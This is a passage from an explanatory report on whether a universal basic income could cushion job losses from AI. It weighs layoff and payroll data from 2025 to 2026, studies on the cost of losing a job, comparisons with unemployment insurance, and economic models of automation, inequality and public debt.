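The Kenyan evidence on prices applies in part to the United States. American businesses already use their capacity over 20% more fully than those in Nigeria or Sierra Leone, according to Walker and colleagues, so a large payment in normal times would push up prices sooner than it did in Kenya. If AI put many people out of work, there would be more idle capacity, and software can often serve an extra customer at little cost. The supply of land, however, is fixed. In the Kenyan villages with regular payments or lump sums, owners' estimates of their land's value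 rose by more than the cash they had received. These estimates are rough, because few people there sell land and some owners had improved their buildings, but they suggest that a basic income would be more likely to raise rents than the price of goods that businesses can easily supply.

The findings on jobs and incomes are the hardest to apply to job loss from AI. In Alaska, the estimated boost to employment depends on each $100,000 of spending creating 1.9 jobs. If automation halved that number, the boost would shrink from 1.0 percentage point to 0.5, and the predicted overall fall in employment would grow from 0.7 points to 1.2. If machines met all of the new demand, only the income effect would remain, and employment would fall by 1.7 points. There is more detail on this case in economic models of automation.

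Applying the Kenyan results to the United States raises another problem, because most of the extra income in Kenya was profit, not wages. It spread through the villages because the mill and shop owners lived there and spent their earnings nearby. An American who spends a basic income on an automated service would add to the profits of shareholders who may live anywhere and save much of what they earn.

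The local effect would be strongest for work that people still do in person, such as care, cooking and home repairs. In Alaska, industries that serve local customers kept their workers, while those that sell elsewhere seem to have lost some. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI might find work in local services, probably at lower pay, as long as their neighbours have money to spend.

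## How much of a lost wage a basic income would replace

How much $1,000 a month would help after a job loss depends on who loses work, what they earned and how long they take to recover. By late 2026, AI had not caused job losses large enough to stand out in national statistics. It had probably made it harder for young people to get a first office job, though economists disagree about how much of that difficulty is due to AI.

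### How much work AI had removed by late 2026

Newspapers most often quote figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts the job cuts that American employers announce. In November 2026, employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 cuts, or 28% of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January to November, they named it as a reason for 142,393 cuts, 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

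Supporters of basic income use this series as evidence of displacement. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, repeats an earlier total of 87,000 cuts "attributed directly to AI" between January and May. Employers made those attributions themselves, and nobody checked them. A company may blame AI when the real reason is weak sales or too much hiring during the pandemic, which critics call AI washing. Some of the cuts are also only planned. Procter & Gamble, which gave AI as one of its reasons, intends to shrink its product supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The monthly totals also vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, according to CME Group (2026), and for 1,265 in October.

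The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI is small, even at face value. In one week around the end of November, 181,000 Americans filed new claims for unemployment insurance, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). That was the fewest since 1969, but still more than the number of cuts employers had blamed on AI in eleven months. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21% in a year, partly because the total fell by 41%, to 692,510 (totals from Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). More than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been unusually heavy in 2025.

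The count also includes only layoffs that companies announce, so it leaves out vacancies that nobody advertised and freelancers whose clients stopped sending work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI. They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, and split occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group where a model could help most.

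Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Older workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

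The 19% compares two groups of occupations, so it is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Some people who would have become junior programmers presumably found work in the other group. Total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2% lower than in November 2022, although employment in every older age group had grown.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, some of the trends diverged before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. Their summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates controlling for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

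The main rival explanation is interest rates. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to claim unemployment benefits. In occupations exposed to AI, that likelihood began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and levelled off afterwards. The change tracked the Federal Reserve's interest rate so closely that, after they controlled for the rate, exposure to AI explained almost nothing more. Graduates from 2021 onwards also entered exposed jobs less often than earlier graduates, a decline that began before ChatGPT.

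This is a strong argument against blaming AI for the weak job market of 2022 and 2023, but it is weaker for the period that followed. The insurance records end in October 2025, and the data on graduates' first jobs end in December 2024. In the payroll data, the gap for young workers widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, well after interest rates had peaked. Insurance records also leave out people who have never had a job, the payroll study's main focus.

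Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. In state employment records up to the end of 2025, young workers in exposed industries had lost about 16% relative to other industries and to older workers. A national household survey gave about 12%, which fell to 2% when they averaged the data differently. The same measure showed falls of about 15% and 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath, so young people in these industries can evidently lose this much ground without generative AI.

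Unlike in the earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries did not lose jobs this time. The earlier falls also followed recessions, while the recent one came without a downturn and is larger than the usual range for such periods. AI is a plausible reason why young workers lost jobs without a wider recession, but Meng and Chen conclude that their data can't establish it.

The official US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million (Carbonaro (2026), *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). This doesn't mean that more people found jobs, because the number of people in work barely changed. The labour force shrank by a million over the same year (Rainey (2026), *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). If all of those people had stayed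 and looked for work without finding it, the rate would have been about 4.6%. Economists mostly attribute the shrinkage to retirement and lower immigration.

Earlier national studies also mostly found no effect of AI on employment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one from Denmark and one from the United States that found no link between AI and total employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. These studies cover AI only up to 2025. Frank and colleagues, who are sceptical about AI's role so far, note that the length of task a model can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Stable employment figures up to mid-2026 are therefore weak evidence about employment in 2028.

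### What a layoff costs

Economists usually measure what people lose in a layoff by comparing workers at firms that cut much of their staff at once with similar workers at firms that didn't. Mass layoffs allow a fairer comparison than individual dismissals because a firm that closes a plant isn't singling out its weakest workers.

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), a model for later research, tracked Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs after at least six years with the same employer. Their earnings began to fall before they lost their jobs, dropped sharply when they did, and settled at about 25% below what they would otherwise have earned. The losses varied little by age or sex, and were large even for people who found a new job at a similar firm.

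Pennsylvania's steel industry was collapsing at the time, so a 25% earnings loss may be high for other places. Couch and Placzek did a similar analysis for Connecticut in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (2010) and found earnings losses of about a third at first and 12% to 15% six years later.

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records to add up 20 years of losses for men who had held their jobs for at least three years before a mass layoff. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years. Both totals discount future losses by 5% a year, so a dollar lost in ten years counts as about 61 cents. The higher figure is more relevant to a wave of job losses from AI, because many people would be looking for work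 at once.

A worker whose whole occupation is shrinking is probably worse off than these averages suggest. Huckfeldt found in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (2022) that the cost of losing a job falls mostly on people who go back to work in a lower-skilled occupation. A claims processor who finds the same work at another insurer recovers fairly well, unlike one who takes a warehouse job. If AI removed claims processing everywhere, more claims processors would have to move to lower-skilled work.

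Young people who can't get a first job lose less, and for a shorter time. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found that Canadians who graduated into a recession that raised unemployment by 5 percentage points earned about 9% less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten. Graduates recovered partly by moving to better employers as the economy picked up, which would be harder if junior jobs did not come back.

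### A flat payment against a lost wage

A payment of $12,000 a year replaces 40% of a $30,000 wage, 20% of a $60,000 wage and 12% of a $100,000 wage. On its own it would leave a single person below the federal poverty line, which was $15,650 in 2025.

Unlike a basic income, unemployment benefits rise with the old wage until they reach a cap. The cap and the number of weeks covered vary widely between states. California pays roughly half the old weekly wage for up to 26 weeks, with a cap that has been $450 a week since 2005. A worker reaches the cap at a salary of about $46,800. The table shows what somebody in California would get from each scheme if they stayed out of work for the whole period, and what percentage of their lost wages that would replace.

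| Old salary | Insurance over six months | Basic income over six months | Insurance over two years | Basic income over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $5,000 (50%) | $6,000 (60%) | $5,000 (13%) | $24,000 (60%) |
| $30,000 | $7,500 (50%) | $6,000 (40%) | $7,500 (13%) | $24,000 (40%) |
| $60,000 | $11,700 (39%) | $6,000 (20%) | $11,700 (10%) | $24,000 (20%) |
| $100,000 | $11,700 (23%) | $6,000 (12%) | $11,700 (6%) | $24,000 (12%) |

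For the first six months, unemployment insurance pays more than the basic income to anyone who earned over $24,000. Insurance then stops, while the basic income continues. The total paid by the basic income overtakes the total paid by insurance after seven and a half months for the worker who earned $30,000 and after nearly twelve for the one who earned $100,000. The average spell without a job in the control group of the Texas and Illinois experiment was 7.8 months, so a typical low earner would receive about the same total from either scheme.

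In Florida, the total paid by a basic income would exceed total unemployment benefits much sooner. The state pays at most $275 a week in benefits, and for only 12 weeks when its unemployment rate is 5% or lower. A basic income of $1,000 a month would pass that $3,300 maximum in the fourth month, whatever the worker had earned.

Lawmakers can also extend unemployment insurance, and in bad times they do. Federal law adds 13 to 20 weeks in states where unemployment is high, and after the 2008 recession Congress raised the maximum to 99 weeks in the worst-hit states. At California's rates, 99 weeks would pay about $28,600 to a worker who earned $30,000 and $44,550 to one who earned $100,000, both more than two years of basic income. So the advantage of basic income over two years depends mostly on Congress keeping the usual 26-week limit, which it probably wouldn't do in a crisis caused by AI.

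A country could pay both unemployment insurance and a basic income. For six months, the two together would replace 90% of the lost wage for a Californian who had earned $30,000 a year and 35% for one who had earned $100,000. Some low earners would then have little reason to hurry back to work, because they would be getting nearly as much as before.

These percentages also overstate how much a basic income would help after a layoff, because the worker was already receiving it. Someone with a $30,000 salary and a $12,000 basic income has $42,000 a year before tax. Losing the job leaves them with $12,000, or 29% of their old income. The basic income still gives them that minimum, but it makes up for none of the lost $30,000 unless they saved some of the payments while working. In Texas and Illinois, recipients saved almost nothing.

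A basic income does better at replacing the long-term earnings losses that follow a layoff. Unemployment insurance replaces little of them because it stops when a person finds a job. If displaced workers end up earning 25% less, as they did in Pennsylvania, a worker who used to earn $30,000 loses $7,500 a year, which a basic income of $12,000 a year more than covers. The same payment covers four-fifths of the $15,000 loss for a worker who earned $60,000, and just under half of the loss for one who earned $100,000.

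Over 20 years, discounted as in Davis and von Wachter's study, the payments are worth about $150,000. A man earning $30,000 who lost his job in a recession would lose 2.8 years' pay, or $84,000, and a man earning $100,000 would lose $280,000. The payments would therefore cover all of the first man's loss and about half of the second's, but both men would also pay whatever taxes funded the payments, as would people who never lost a job.

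### Who needs it most

A flat payment replaces a larger share of a low wage than of a high one, but low-wage workers are not the obvious victims of AI. In Frank and colleagues' data, construction is the least exposed group of occupations and computing and mathematics the most exposed. Insurance employers were among those that attributed job cuts to AI in November 2026, and they announced 5,711 cuts that month for all reasons, the most in any month on record. A claims manager earning $100,000 would get more from California's unemployment insurance than from a basic income for almost a year, and neither would come close to covering a mortgage in an expensive city.

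A benefit tied to the old wage, with a much higher cap, would better protect that manager. Wage insurance does the same for people who take a new job at lower pay. Finland's unemployment funds already pay benefits linked to old wages.

Unemployment insurance is least able to help the people AI has most plausibly made worse off, because it is based on past wages and people who were never hired can't claim it. If the payroll study is right, firms have so far responded to AI more by not hiring than by firing. Frank and colleagues note that recent graduates may not be eligible for unemployment insurance and so do not appear in their data. A 23-year-old who has spent a year applying for junior analyst jobs gets $0 from California's insurance and would get $12,000 from a basic income.

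Freelancers can lose income without being laid off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT came out, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. A freelance writer who gradually loses clients has no layoff to report, and payroll records don't count her because they cover employees.

According to the Labor Department, fewer than a third of unemployed Americans draw state unemployment benefits in ordinary years. The others have used up their benefits, quit their last job, earned too little to qualify or never applied.

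The best argument for a basic income as a response to AI in its present form is that it would help people who cannot find work. The evidence so far fits this smaller group better than the millions of laid-off workers in the usual argument. For them, $12,000 a year is a lot of money, though an entry-level office job paying $45,000 would be far better.

A narrower alternative to a basic income is to extend unemployment benefits to people whom ordinary insurance doesn't cover. During the pandemic, Congress did this temporarily for self-employed and gig workers, and millions of them drew benefits. A government could make such a programme permanent and add an allowance for people looking for their first job, as several European countries do. But under the pandemic programme, states took weeks or months to build new claims systems, and fraudsters stole billions of dollars, partly because officials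 had no employer records to check freelancers' claims against. A payment that goes to everybody would not need these checks. Whether that simplicity is worth the cost of paying the great majority who have jobs depends on how many people the narrower scheme would miss.

Mureithi also reports that Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, the association behind the German trial, wants a basic income in place before a crisis in the labour market. A worker whose occupation fades gradually may cut back, borrow and sell things for a year before any official would recognise a job loss. A monthly payment already in place would reach that worker sooner because it wouldn't depend on that recognition.

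### What cash does not replace

Even if a government replaced the whole wage, people who lost their jobs would probably still be worse off, because work gives them things besides money.

In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (September 2026), Chan, Bales and two colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed research on people who already live without ordinary jobs. They looked at unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, spouses who depend on a partner's income, and Gulf state citizens with well-paid government jobs.

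Unemployment lowers people's life satisfaction and damages their mental health by more than the lost income can explain, and the damage grows the longer they are out of work. Studies of plant closures find the same effect, so the explanation can't simply be that unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs. Day-to-day mood often suffers less, perhaps because many people don't enjoy their work while doing it.

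Sullivan and von Wachter found in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) that the death rate of long-serving male workers was 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. Lost earnings may well account for part of that increase, and a basic income might help with that part. Basic income recipients in Texas and Illinois showed no improvement in physical health, which is not encouraging, but they had not recently lost a career.

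Retirees, who also have no job, are mostly content. Chan and colleagues think the main difference between them and unemployed people is choice. People who choose when to retire do well, while those whose employers push them out early do worse. When unemployed people reach retirement age and are no longer expected to have a job, their well-being can rise even though their income and daily routine have not changed.

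If that is right, the way a country regards people without work matters as much as the size of the payment. A universal payment has some advantage here because everyone gets it and nobody has to prove that they failed to find a job. The higher life satisfaction among Finland's recipients fits this explanation, though the evidence for it is weak. Chan and colleagues expect the old attitudes to persist for some time, especially if AI takes some people's jobs but not their neighbours'.

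Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. This is a reason to doubt that a basic income would lead most people to quit their jobs, and it suggests that people want something from work that money doesn't provide. Unlike lottery winners, however, displaced workers can't choose to keep their jobs.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), by Hussam, Kelley, Lane and Zahra, provides the cleanest comparison of work with cash. It describes an experiment that randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, living in camps in Bangladesh, into three groups. One group got paid work for about two months, another got weekly cash of the same value without working, and the third was a control group. Because the first two groups received the same amount, any difference between them had to come from the work. The work improved mental well-being substantially more than the cash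 did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay.

People in the camps valued the work for itself even though they were very poor. But they had hardly any legal way to earn a living in Bangladesh, and the effect is probably smaller for an accountant in Ohio with friends, a gym and perhaps a church. The job was also new and short, so people had little time to get bored with it, and the experiment didn't take a job away from anyone.

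Chan and colleagues conclude that material measures alone, such as a UBI, are "valuable but highly insufficient". They chose the studies by judgement rather than by a fixed protocol, so the selection may be biased, but the main finding on unemployment rests on a large and consistent literature. That finding also helps explain why the pilots' gains in well-being often faded, since the pilots gave people money without trying to change anything else about their days.

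The suggested substitutes for a lost job are volunteering, civic roles and state-provided jobs, but each has problems. Volunteering helps retirees, but they have usually finished a career and have a pension. Recipients in Texas and Illinois spent their extra time mainly on leisure, and it is not obvious that a laid-off worker on $12,000 a year would do otherwise.

In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. These jobs can keep people satisfied with their lives, but they also lead people to hold out for government pay, so few will take private jobs. They also leave citizens dependent on a state that could withdraw the posts. A basic income carries the same risk of dependence if it becomes most people's main income. Chan and colleagues give the example of spouses who rely entirely on a partner's earnings,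 some of whom stay in unhappy marriages because they can't afford to leave.

A public job would also have to be worth doing. The refugees' work was useful, if only to the researchers, but a scheme that paid displaced programmers to do nothing in an office might leave them with neither useful work nor free time. There is plenty of unmet need for care, tutoring and repairs. A cash payment could make such jobs easier to take, because someone who receives $1,000 a month can live on a lower wage.

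## What economic models say about basic income under automation

Every pilot so far has taken place in an economy where most adults could find some kind of work. Nobody can run a trial in an economy that needs hardly any labour, so economists use mathematical models to work out what a basic income would do there. The models give exact answers, but those answers depend on the assumptions. Economists who disagree about basic income mostly disagree about who spends the money that firms save, who owns the machines, and whether people who lose their jobs find new ones.

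### Why firms might automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a model around Martin Ford's point that jobs give consumers their purchasing power. In the model, N identical firms sell the same product, and each decides what share of its jobs to hand to AI. Automating a job saves the firm s, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes ℓ of spending on the industry's products, because the displaced worker has less to spend. The firms share the industry's sales equally, so the firm that automated the job loses only ℓ/N and its competitors lose the rest. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, at a rate set by k. A firm stops when the difficulty of the next job uses up the gain:

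share of jobs each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss:

most profitable share for all firms together = (s − ℓ) / k

Suppose a job pays $50,000 and AI can do it for $20,000, which saves the firm $30,000. The displaced worker recovers a fifth of the old wage, so their income falls by $40,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $20,000 in sales. As fractions of the wage, the saving s is 0.6 and the lost sales ℓ are 0.4. With ten firms and k equal to 1, each firm automates 0.6 − 0.4/10 = 0.56, or 56% of its jobs. Their combined profit would be highest if each automated only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, or 20%.

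This hurts owners as well as workers. Each firm's profit per original job is $1,000 higher than with no automation if all ten firms stop at 20%, and $2,240 lower if all ten go to 56%. If one firm stopped at 20% while the other nine went to 56%, its profit per original job would be $5,480 lower than with no automation, because it would still lose the sales and would miss most of the savings. Each firm therefore has no reason to stop at 20% alone, even though it can see that all ten would earn more if they all did.

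If every worker, employed or not, also receives a basic income of $12,000 a year and spends half of it on the industry's products, sales rise by $6,000 per original job, whether or not a particular firm automates. Automating one more job still saves a firm $30,000. It also still costs the firm $2,000 in sales, because a displaced worker still spends $20,000 less than an employed one. In this model, the basic income therefore does not slow automation, and firms still automate 56% of jobs. It does raise living standards, with a displaced worker's income rising from $10,000 to $22,000.

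Unlike a basic income, help that goes only to displaced workers narrows the difference in spending. If wage insurance and unemployment benefits raised the share of the old wage that a displaced worker recovers from 20% to 60%, the lost spending would halve to $10,000. Firms would automate slightly more jobs (58%), but the share that would maximize their combined profits would double to 40%. The gap would shrink from 36 percentage points to 18 because each layoff would reduce spending by less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated job, $18,000 in this example, closes the gap completely.

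Competition makes the problem worse. A monopoly would stop at 20% automation because it would bear the whole loss, while two firms would go to 40% and a very large number would approach 60%. A basic income could add to the problem, since higher sales attract new firms, but the effect is small here. Doubling the number of firms from ten to twenty would raise automation only from 56% to 58%.

The model's weakest assumption is about the money that firms save. In the basic version, owners spend none of it on the industry's products. If they spent two-thirds of their profits there, an extension of the model implies that firms would automate 50% of jobs, still far above 20%. But money that owners spend elsewhere, or invest, also creates demand. A new data centre, for example, needs steel, chips and electricians. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2026, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics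 of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind, and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely. If job losses did cause demand to fall, Korinek recommends in his slides that governments respond with spending and taxes rather than interest rates. A basic income would be one way to deliver that spending.

Firms in the basic version of the model always produce the same amount and lower the price until it all sells, so lost spending makes goods cheaper. The losses to workers and owners are measured in money, so they overstate how much less people can buy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a similar point about AI that raises output. They also say that layoffs have not yet reached a scale where the effect could be detected. The sign would be falling profits in industries where many competing firms are laying people off.

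### What an equal payment does to inequality

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, ask how a country could share income once AI can do every essential task. They note that people own capital much more unequally than skills. They measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. A shift of income from wages to capital therefore widens the gap between rich and poor.

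In some economic models, a basic income by itself does not change the variance of incomes, which measures how far they lie from the average. For example, if three people with incomes of $10,000, $40,000 and $100,000 each receive $12,000, the average also rises by $12,000. Each person's income is as far from the average as before, and the richest person still has $90,000 more than the poorest.

The result changes when the payment is funded by a tax. A 24% tax on all three incomes would raise the $36,000 needed and reduce the gap between richest and poorest to $68,400. The tax alone would narrow the gap by the same amount. Growiec and colleagues therefore treat the source of the money as the key question and favour a payment funded by taxes on capital.

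But variance is a poor measure of how well a basic income works as a buffer. In the same example, the poorest person's income nearly doubles, from $10,000 to $19,600 after tax, entirely because of the payment. Measures that compare incomes as proportions also reflect the payment. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.32 before any tax because the payment is large relative to the incomes, whereas Growiec and colleagues expect it to change slightly. The variance in their own formulas would also fall, because they divide each income by the average.

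They would also tie the payment to total output or the stock of capital, so that it grows with the economy. A fixed payment would shrink relative to output, and faster growth would shrink it more quickly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model an extreme case in which output grows by 15% a year by 2030. If that continued for a decade, output would quadruple, and a fixed payment that began at 12% of output per person would fall to 3%.

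A basic income that rose only with prices would buy as much food in ten years as it does now, but recipients would be competing for homes with people whose incomes had risen several times over. A payment fixed as a share of output would avoid this. Trammell and Ho suggest that "universal high income" might be a better name for the payment in an economy growing that fast. Elon Musk uses the same phrase, according to Semafor. Growiec and colleagues warn that owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their profits.

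### Skills across generations

A permanent payment could also change what people think is worth learning. Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment*, fitted a model of successive generations to US data. Parents in the model invest in their children's skills, young adults decide whether to go to college, and everybody chooses how much to work and save. Daruich and Fernández then gave every household in the model a yearly payment at about the poverty line, funded by higher taxes.

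Those taxes cause most of the harm. Suppose a degree raises a person's earnings by $30,000 a year. With a 30% tax on extra earnings the graduate keeps $21,000, and with a 50% tax only $15,000, so fewer people think the degree is worth the effort. A less skilled workforce earns less and pays less tax, so the government must raise rates again to fund the same payment. People also save less when they have a guaranteed income to fall back on, which leaves less money for investment. Poorer parents have more to spend on their children, but in the model this does not offset these losses.

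Because the effects take decades to build up, most adults alive when the payment starts would vote for it, but later generations would be better off without it. Support would be especially likely among older workers without a degree, who would receive the money and made their choices about education long ago. The pilots can't test this prediction. Recipients in Texas and Illinois hardly changed how much they studied, but they faced no tax increase and knew the payments would last only three years.

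Daruich and Fernández model automation as a higher risk of being forced out of work, which makes a guaranteed income more valuable as insurance. They conclude that a basic income may help people during a transitional period if their skills have become obsolete and they can't easily learn new ones, while better education keeps later generations employable.

The case against a permanent payment depends on skills continuing to pay off. If a degree had only a 50% chance of leading to a job, its average gain after a 30% tax would fall from $21,000 to $10,500, even without a basic income. If it had no chance, wage taxes could not discourage anyone from studying, so the objection about skills would disappear. But those taxes would also raise no money, and the government would have to fund the payment from another source.

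### When the funding holds

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tests whether a government could keep paying a basic income as AI shifts income from wages to capital. It simulates many households, firms, a government and the rest of the world. Every payment by one party is income for another, so a government that spends more than it collects has to borrow the difference from one of the others.

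A universal income stays affordable in the simulation if taxes are adequate, whether households, the state or foreigners own the capital. Some governments even collect enough to build up a fund of shares. But if the government promises the payment and taxes too little of the economy, its debt grows explosively. This happens when the interest rate is higher than the growth rate, because debt then grows faster than the economy that has to support it:

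next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + deficit

Here the debt ratio is debt divided by output, r is the interest rate, g is the growth rate, and the deficit is the yearly shortfall before interest, as a share of output. Suppose the government starts with debt equal to 100% of output and the payment leaves it with a deficit of 4% a year. With interest at 5% and growth at 3%, debt reaches 165% of output after ten years and 339% after thirty. With interest at 3% and growth at 5%, debt would level off at about 210%.

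Faster growth from AI may not solve this. According to Korinek's slides, the underlying interest rate rises along with growth in an economy that runs on machines. A government that counted on growth to pay off its debts could therefore also face higher borrowing costs.

How easily a government can fund a basic income also depends on who owns the AI. American companies own much of the most valuable AI, so the profits stay in the United States, where the government can tax the profits or the people who own the companies. In Britain or the European Union, much of the money leaves as licence fees. Wossnig puts this outflow at about an eighth of output and thinks it could reach a quarter, or nearly half in the extreme, if AI companies gain more power over prices. In the standard case, foreigners come to own about 70% of the country's capital. Governments there would lose tax on wages without gaining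 much tax on profits, so they would struggle most to fund a basic income.

In the simulation, income taxes and a basic income also left the Gini coefficient for wealth close to 0.63, its value with no intervention. Wealth taxes cut it to about 0.15.

Wossnig presents these results as comparisons that hold under the model's assumptions. A particularly important assumption is that the simulated economy always runs at full capacity and savings always become investment. This rules out the loss of demand that drives the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, so the two models are incompatible on this point.

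*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income in an AI-Automated Economy* (2025) models a basic income funded by AI profits. Funding is easier when a few firms control the most advanced systems, because they earn more than a normal return, and harder when firms compete on price. But some of those larger profits come from higher prices, which people receiving the basic income also pay.

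### Whether people keep finding new work

In the past, people who lost work to machines mostly moved on to other tasks, and most of these results change if that continues. Growiec and colleagues set out three cases:

| What AI can do | Who receives the income in the long run | What happens to inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people do their work | Workers and owners of machines | Rises a little, then falls back |
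| Does some essential tasks alone | Workers and owners of machines | Rises for longer, then falls back |
| Does every essential task alone | Almost entirely owners of machines | Rises and stays high |

In economic models of automation, income goes to whatever is scarce. Suppose an insurer's AI can process any number of claims, but a person still has to inspect each damaged house. The more claims the AI handles, the more inspectors the insurer needs, and their pay rises. As long as one essential task needs people, wages keep a substantial share of output. Once no task does, computers and robots become scarce, and their owners collect nearly all income. A basic income would be temporary support while some essential task still needs people, and a main source of income once none does.

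The result in *The AI Layoff Trap* would change just as much if displaced workers found jobs that paid 20% more than their old ones. Layoffs would then add to spending, and firms in the earlier example would automate too few jobs, 61% rather than the 70% that would be best for all of them together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention data centres and energy as possible sources of better-paid jobs, but they think such gains are unlikely to be widespread because displaced workers in the past suffered large and lasting losses.

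Korinek and colleagues model the years from 2026 to 2030, with displaced workers searching for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. At that share, output would have to be a third larger for total wages to stay the same. The median American adult they surveyed expects something in between, with output up 8% by 2030 and cognitive employment down 4%.

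Even in the extreme scenario, 45% of income still comes from work, and people have other jobs to look for. That is a severe labour market crisis, but not the economy without work that Growiec and colleagues describe in their third case. The models that most strongly support a permanent basic income therefore concern a later and less certain period than the forecasts for 2030.

### Universal or targeted help

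Economists who expect new work to appear mostly want help to go to people who lose their jobs. Strain's wage insurance and Luck's expanded unemployment insurance would do this, as would the transition insurance for workers displaced by AI that Litan proposes in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. If AI displaced one worker in 20, sending $12,000 to every worker would cost twenty times as much as sending it only to the displaced. *The AI Layoff Trap* also favours targeted help on this point, because a universal payment does not reduce the spending lost with each layoff.

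Job creation has the same advantage. A displaced worker with a public job spends much of what they spent before, and also keeps the parts of work that cash doesn't replace. But somebody has to find enough useful jobs. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (June 2026) sorts policies for workers into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. A basic income is a buffer, so it leaves open what a government should do about the pace and direction of automation.

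Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, doubts that the problem is new. Most Americans have no job at any given time, since they are children, retired, caring for relatives or otherwise out of work. Rich countries already support such people with pensions, unemployment benefits, free education and health care, and more productive technology makes this easier to afford. Bruenig thinks this holds however much unemployment AI causes. The argument is strong on how to distribute money but weaker on how to raise it, because taxes on wages now fund much of this support.

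Supporters of a small universal payment want it in place before anybody knows which forecast is right. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, called direct payments a necessary "insurance policy", according to Semafor's April 2026 summary of the debate. Marinescu's plan includes such a payment alongside targeted help. The damage in Daruich and Fernández's model comes largely from high taxes, so a small payment would do little harm.

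The best argument for basic income over targeted help is that targeted help may miss the early effects of AI. Imas has summarised a model, built with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, in which AI will probably affect wages before employment, with larger changes coming when AI agents learn to coordinate. A claims processor whose salary falls from $40,000 to $25,000 without a layoff would get nothing from unemployment insurance or wage insurance.

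An obvious way to make a payment grow with automation is to tie it to labour's share of income. US output is roughly $90,000 per person, so a fall in that share from 60% to 45% would move about $13,500 per person a year from workers to owners. A government could start the payment near zero and pay out a fixed fraction of any such shift. But labour's share also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Wossnig cites research that attributes much of capital's past gains to housing and to firms' higher profit margins, so rising rents could increase the payment even without more automation.

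### The DeepMind Institute's comparison

A paper and an essay from Google DeepMind share the title *Economic Policy for AGI*. The paper compares 24 measures. The essay, which Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas wrote for the DeepMind Institute in July 2026, evaluates eleven on welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, feasibility, and agency, meaning how much power people keep over their lives and governments.

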